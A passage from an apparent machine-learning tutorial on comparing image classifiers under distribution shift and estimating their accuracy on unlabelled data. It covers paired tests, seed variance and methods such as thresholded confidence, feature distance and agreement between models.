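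Accuracy totals aren't enough for a paired test, so researchers have to save the prediction for every image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give another reason to save them in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, which pairs one model's predictions on a clean image and an altered copy instead of pairing two models' predictions. The drop in accuracy equals the share of predictions that become wrong minus the share that become right, and the totals show only this difference. A model with 5 predictions that become wrong and none that become right has the same drop in accuracy as one with 105 that become wrong and 100 that become right, but its predictions are far more stable.

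They also used the matched records to predict which images would fail after being photographed on a screen. For each image, they averaged the model's confidence in the correct class over several artificial corruptions. Across 44 classifiers, testing the 20% of images with the lowest averages found 67% of the failures under mild conditions, compared with 58% using confidence on the clean image. The ranking got worse when they reassigned the corruption results to other images of the same class, so its accuracy depended partly on each image's own results.

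A paired test on images compares two particular networks rather than the methods that produced them. Training with the same method but a different random seed gives a different network, and the seed can affect the result more than the method does. With one source on CIFAR-10-W, SD led ERM by 0.43 points, but SD's average had a standard deviation of 4.28 points over three runs. On a nearly balanced version of the test sets, SD fell slightly below ERM and SagNet came first, so these results don't establish which method is best.

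SD's 1.16-point lead with four sources is more convincing. The standard deviations were about half a point, so the lead is 2.8 times its standard error. That barely passes the usual 5% threshold for three runs per method, and picking the best of ten alternatives makes a chance lead more likely. But SD also came first with two and three sources. These results aren't independent, because they use the same test sets and their training sources appear to overlap.

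Researchers can also reduce the noise by giving both methods the same data split and seed, then analysing the differences between the paired runs. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) applies this idea to rules for choosing a checkpoint, a saved state of a network during training. Each of its 540 runs has 51 checkpoints, and every rule chooses from the same 51, so luck in training can't favour one rule. The study developed part of its method on PACS and fixed that part before the 360 runs on two other datasets. It labels the comparisons that depend on another part exploratory, because that part was not fixed in advance.

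More images or seeds can't make up for having few test domains, and Camelyon17 has only one test hospital. A claim about new hospitals needs results from several of them, with each hospital counted as one observation.

### A checklist for comparisons

1. Give the baseline the same network, data augmentation, hyperparameter search and computing budget as the new method.
2. Choose one selection rule before testing, use it for every method, and label any result that relied on test-domain data.
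3. Start all methods from the same pretrained weights, and report the score of the pretrained model without further training where it can already classify the images.
4. Hold out whole datasets or domains, together with any close relatives.
5. List what each training source contains, and keep the number of images fixed when comparing numbers of sources.
6. Report results for each group of domains beside the average.
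7. Save every prediction, and use a paired test when two models share a test set.
8. Repeat the training with several seeds, including the hyperparameter search if possible, and report how much the results vary.

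## Estimating accuracy on a new dataset without labels

All the comparisons so far needed labels for the shifted data. A hospital that installs a new scanner may have thousands of new scans but no confirmed diagnoses, and it must decide whether to trust its classifier. Accuracy prediction means estimating a model's accuracy on a dataset that has no labels. Deng and Zheng (2020) introduced it as "automatic model evaluation" in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*

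Testing such a method takes far more labelled data than using it. A researcher hides the labels of a test set, computes the estimate, and then uses the labels to find the error. One test set gives only one error, which may be small by luck, so the researcher needs many labelled sets with different shifts. Sun and colleagues built the 180 sets of CIFAR-10-W partly for this purpose. The usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap in percentage points between estimated and true accuracy.

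*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* distinguishes estimating one model's accuracy on many datasets from ranking many models on one dataset. A method can do well at one task and badly at the other. For example, a method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 10 points still ranks the models perfectly.

### One unlabelled dataset, two possible accuracies

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that no method can work for every kind of shift. Suppose a classifier labels reddish animals "fox" and greyish ones "badger". In one wood, half the animals are foxes, and 90% of the foxes and 30% of the badgers look reddish, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. In a second wood, 84% of the animals look reddish. There are at least two explanations:

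- **Label shift:** each species looks the same as before, so 90% of the animals must be foxes. The classifier's accuracy is 88%.
- **Covariate shift:** a reddish animal is still a fox 75% of the time, and a greyish one is still a badger 87.5% of the time. The accuracy is 77%.

The unlabelled photographs are the same in both cases, so choosing between 88% and 77% requires an assumption about the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods commonly assume covariate shift, and that researchers have mostly studied the problem under strong assumptions about where the change comes from.

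### Confidence

A classifier gives each class a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence, but networks are often too confident on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues' alternative, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has four steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled ID data. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Set a confidence threshold so that 10% of the ID examples fall below it.
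3. Find the share of the new dataset that falls below the same threshold. Suppose it is 25%.
4. Predict an accuracy of 75%.

ATC's estimate is correct when errors above the threshold are as common as correct answers below it, because the two cancel out. Suppose the new dataset has 1,000 images and 750 of them are above the threshold, so ATC estimates 75% accuracy. If the model is wrong on 150 of those 750 and right on 50 of the 250 below the threshold, its true accuracy is 65%, and ATC overestimates it by 10 points.

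On natural shifts of CIFAR-10, the best version of ATC had a mean error of 2.85 points, compared with 6.89 for average confidence, after Garg and colleagues rescaled the confidences for both methods on ID data. ATC did worse on Living-17, which groups ImageNet's animal categories into 17 broader classes. Its error was 4.21 points when the test images showed the same kinds of animal as the training images, and 11.39 when they showed new kinds.

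Confidence also can't show that a model has begun to call almost everything a cat, so some methods add a measure of how widely the predictions are spread over the classes. One computes the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the table of predicted probabilities, which is large when predictions are confident and varied. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* found the nuclear norm the most robust of 12 measures. But a narrow spread is correct if the new dataset consists mostly of cats, and the nuclear norm became less reliable when Sun and colleagues removed classes from CIFAR-10-W.

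### Distance between features

A second family of methods assumes that accuracy falls as the new data move away from the training data. Deng and Zheng pass both datasets through the classifier and record the activations just before its final layer. If these have means μ and μ′ and covariance matrices Σ and Σ′, the Fréchet distance between the datasets is

‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½).

To convert a distance into an accuracy, the method needs datasets on which the classifier's accuracy is known. These are made from one labelled set by replacing the backgrounds and applying random combinations of changes such as rotation and altered brightness. The copies keep their labels, so the classifier's accuracy on each can be measured. A line fitted from distance to accuracy on these copies is then used to estimate accuracy on the new dataset. Across the altered copies, distance and accuracy had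 a rank correlation of about −0.91.

This approach can underestimate accuracy when distant data is easy. Deng and Zheng trained a classifier on COCO's everyday scenes and tested it on Caltech, a dataset of prominent objects on simple backgrounds. Those backgrounds put Caltech far from COCO, so the line predicted an accuracy of 79.8%, but the classifier reached 93.4%. A small neural network that also received the feature statistics predicted 89.4%. The network could learn that some distant datasets are easy, but only if the altered copies included similar datasets.

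### Agreement between models

Two models agree on an image if they give it the same label, whether or not the label is right. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that where OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy along a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks follows a line too. On the probit scale, the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept. This allows an estimate without OOD labels:

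1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the ID data and on the new data.
2. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b.
3. Check the fit. If the pairs are widely scattered, ID accuracy is probably a poor guide to OOD accuracy as well.
4. If the fit is good, use a and b to convert each network's ID accuracy into a predicted OOD accuracy.

The table gives results for a refined version that also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the new data.

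| Test data | R² of the agreement line | Mean error, agreement | Mean error, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| FMoW | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| iWildCam | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

The check in step 3 correctly flags iWildCam and Camelyon17, but it misses the problem with CIFAR-10.2. The agreement line for CIFAR-10.2 fits almost perfectly, but its slope is 0.839 and the accuracy line's is 0.768. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the agreement line predicts 87.6% OOD accuracy and the accuracy line predicts 83.6%. The method assumes that the two lines coincide, which nobody can confirm without OOD labels.

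Baek and colleagues found matching lines for neural networks but not for other models, such as random forests. The networks can be saved states from a single training run. With these, the method had a mean error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. If every network has learned to label animals on grass as cows, they will all agree that a camel on grass is a cow. Liang and colleagues found that agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly on datasets without a spurious correlation. On datasets with one, agreement was higher than accuracy, so the method would systematically overestimate accuracy.

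### Larger errors on web images

Sun and colleagues tested eight methods on CIFAR-10-W and on 188 artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and its replications. The table gives the mean error for one classifier, a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over the methods.

| Test sets | Mean error (points) |
|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 sets | 3.62 |
| CIFAR-10-W, all 180 sets | 6.65 |
| Searched photographs | 5.26 |
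| Generated images | 6.98 |
| Searched cartoons | 9.14 |

The best method for each classifier also changed between the corrupted sets and CIFAR-10-W. On the corrupted sets, counting the predictions with confidence above 0.9 worked best for ResNet-44, while Bag-of-Prototypes, another method based on features, worked best for two other networks. On CIFAR-10-W, a version of the agreement method had the lowest error for all three, at 4.1 to 4.6 points.

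Averaged over 40 classifiers, however, the agreement method was best on both collections, with errors of 3.32 points on the corrupted sets and 4.45 on CIFAR-10-W. Researchers can therefore use corrupted images to find a good method if they test enough classifiers, though its errors on those images understate its errors on web images. The agreement method still did badly on some kinds of image, such as generated cartoons, where its error was 8.35 points, against 3.15 for the nuclear norm.

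### What the 179 labelled sets provide

To calculate these errors, Sun and colleagues fitted a line relating each method's score to the true accuracy on 179 of the sets. They used the line to predict accuracy on the remaining set, and repeated this for all 180. This is a reasonable way to compare scores on different scales, but it relies on true accuracies from 179 other sets, which a developer would rarely have.

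To fit the line, a developer would need many labelled datasets with the same classes, each from a different shifted source. A hospital with a new scanner may have labels only for scans from the old one. The line also corrects consistent errors, so if a method's estimates were 10 points too high on every web set, fitting the line would remove the whole error. Without labels from shifted sources, the errors would probably be larger than those in the table.

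The protocol also assumes that the new dataset resembles some of the labelled ones. When Sun and colleagues leave out the red pictures from Google, the other 179 sets still include Google pictures in other colours and red pictures from other sites. A harder test would leave out every set from one source or style.

Garg and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Living-17. They estimated accuracy by subtracting the fall in average confidence from ID accuracy, then fitted a line to these estimates on familiar kinds of animal. On new kinds of animal, the line reduced the error from 24.4 points to 13.3. ATC had an error of 10.2 points without a fitted line. Fitting a line on labelled shifts therefore helped with a different shift, but switching to ATC helped more.

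Deng and Zheng's altered copies need no new labels, but using them assumes that artificial changes can stand in for real ones. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a model to predict other models' accuracy, but this training still requires labelled datasets on which their accuracy is already known.

### Ranking models on 29 datasets

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracy, and counted the method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. The table shows a selection of the results.

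| Dataset | Shift | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | New backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Replication | 0.72 | 0.85 | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Artificial corruption | 0.62 | 0.74 | 2 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
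| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | One patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods work on artificial corruptions but can't handle the variety of natural shifts. This is generally true, but nearly every method works on NICO++, a natural shift, and only two work on TinyImageNet-C, an artificial corruption tested at its highest severity. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easy because it has little concept shift.

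The methods did worst on groups that contradict a spurious correlation. In CelebA's training data, most blond people are women, so models tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. These test groups also contain only one class, which could mislead methods that assume predictions will vary. To check this, Yu and colleagues took five methods that don't make this assumption and tested them on one PACS class at a time. The average correlations stayed between 0.64 and 0.79, so for these methods the spurious correlation is the more likely cause of the poor results.

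A high rank correlation can also overstate how much information a method extracts from the new data. The simpler version of the agreement method ranks models exactly by ID accuracy whenever the fitted slope is positive. That ranking is already good where accuracy on the line holds, so a fair test should include ranking by ID accuracy as a baseline.

### When fifty labels do as well

A developer can also label a small random sample of the new dataset. With n labels and a true accuracy of a, the mean absolute error of the estimate is about 0.8 × √(a(1 − a)/n). At 80% accuracy, labelling 23 images gives an error of about 6.65 points, which matches the average error of the label-free methods for ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10-W. Labelling about 50 images reduces the error to 4.5 points, roughly that of the best method. This approach requires no assumption about the shift and no other labelled datasets.

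Estimates without labels are therefore most useful when even 50 labels per dataset cost too much, for example when a company monitors hundreds of data sources that change every week. An estimate that is off by five points can still be used to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60%, but it is too imprecise for choosing between two training methods whose accuracies differ by one point.

An estimate is more trustworthy if the classes and their meanings are unchanged and the developer has already checked the method with labels on a similar shift. A poor fit of the agreement line is a good reason to reject an estimate, but a good fit doesn't guarantee that it is right. High confidence and close agreement are not reassuring if the models may share a shortcut. For example, several X-ray classifiers that all rely on chest tubes to detect disease could all label untreated patients' lungs as healthy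 with high confidence.
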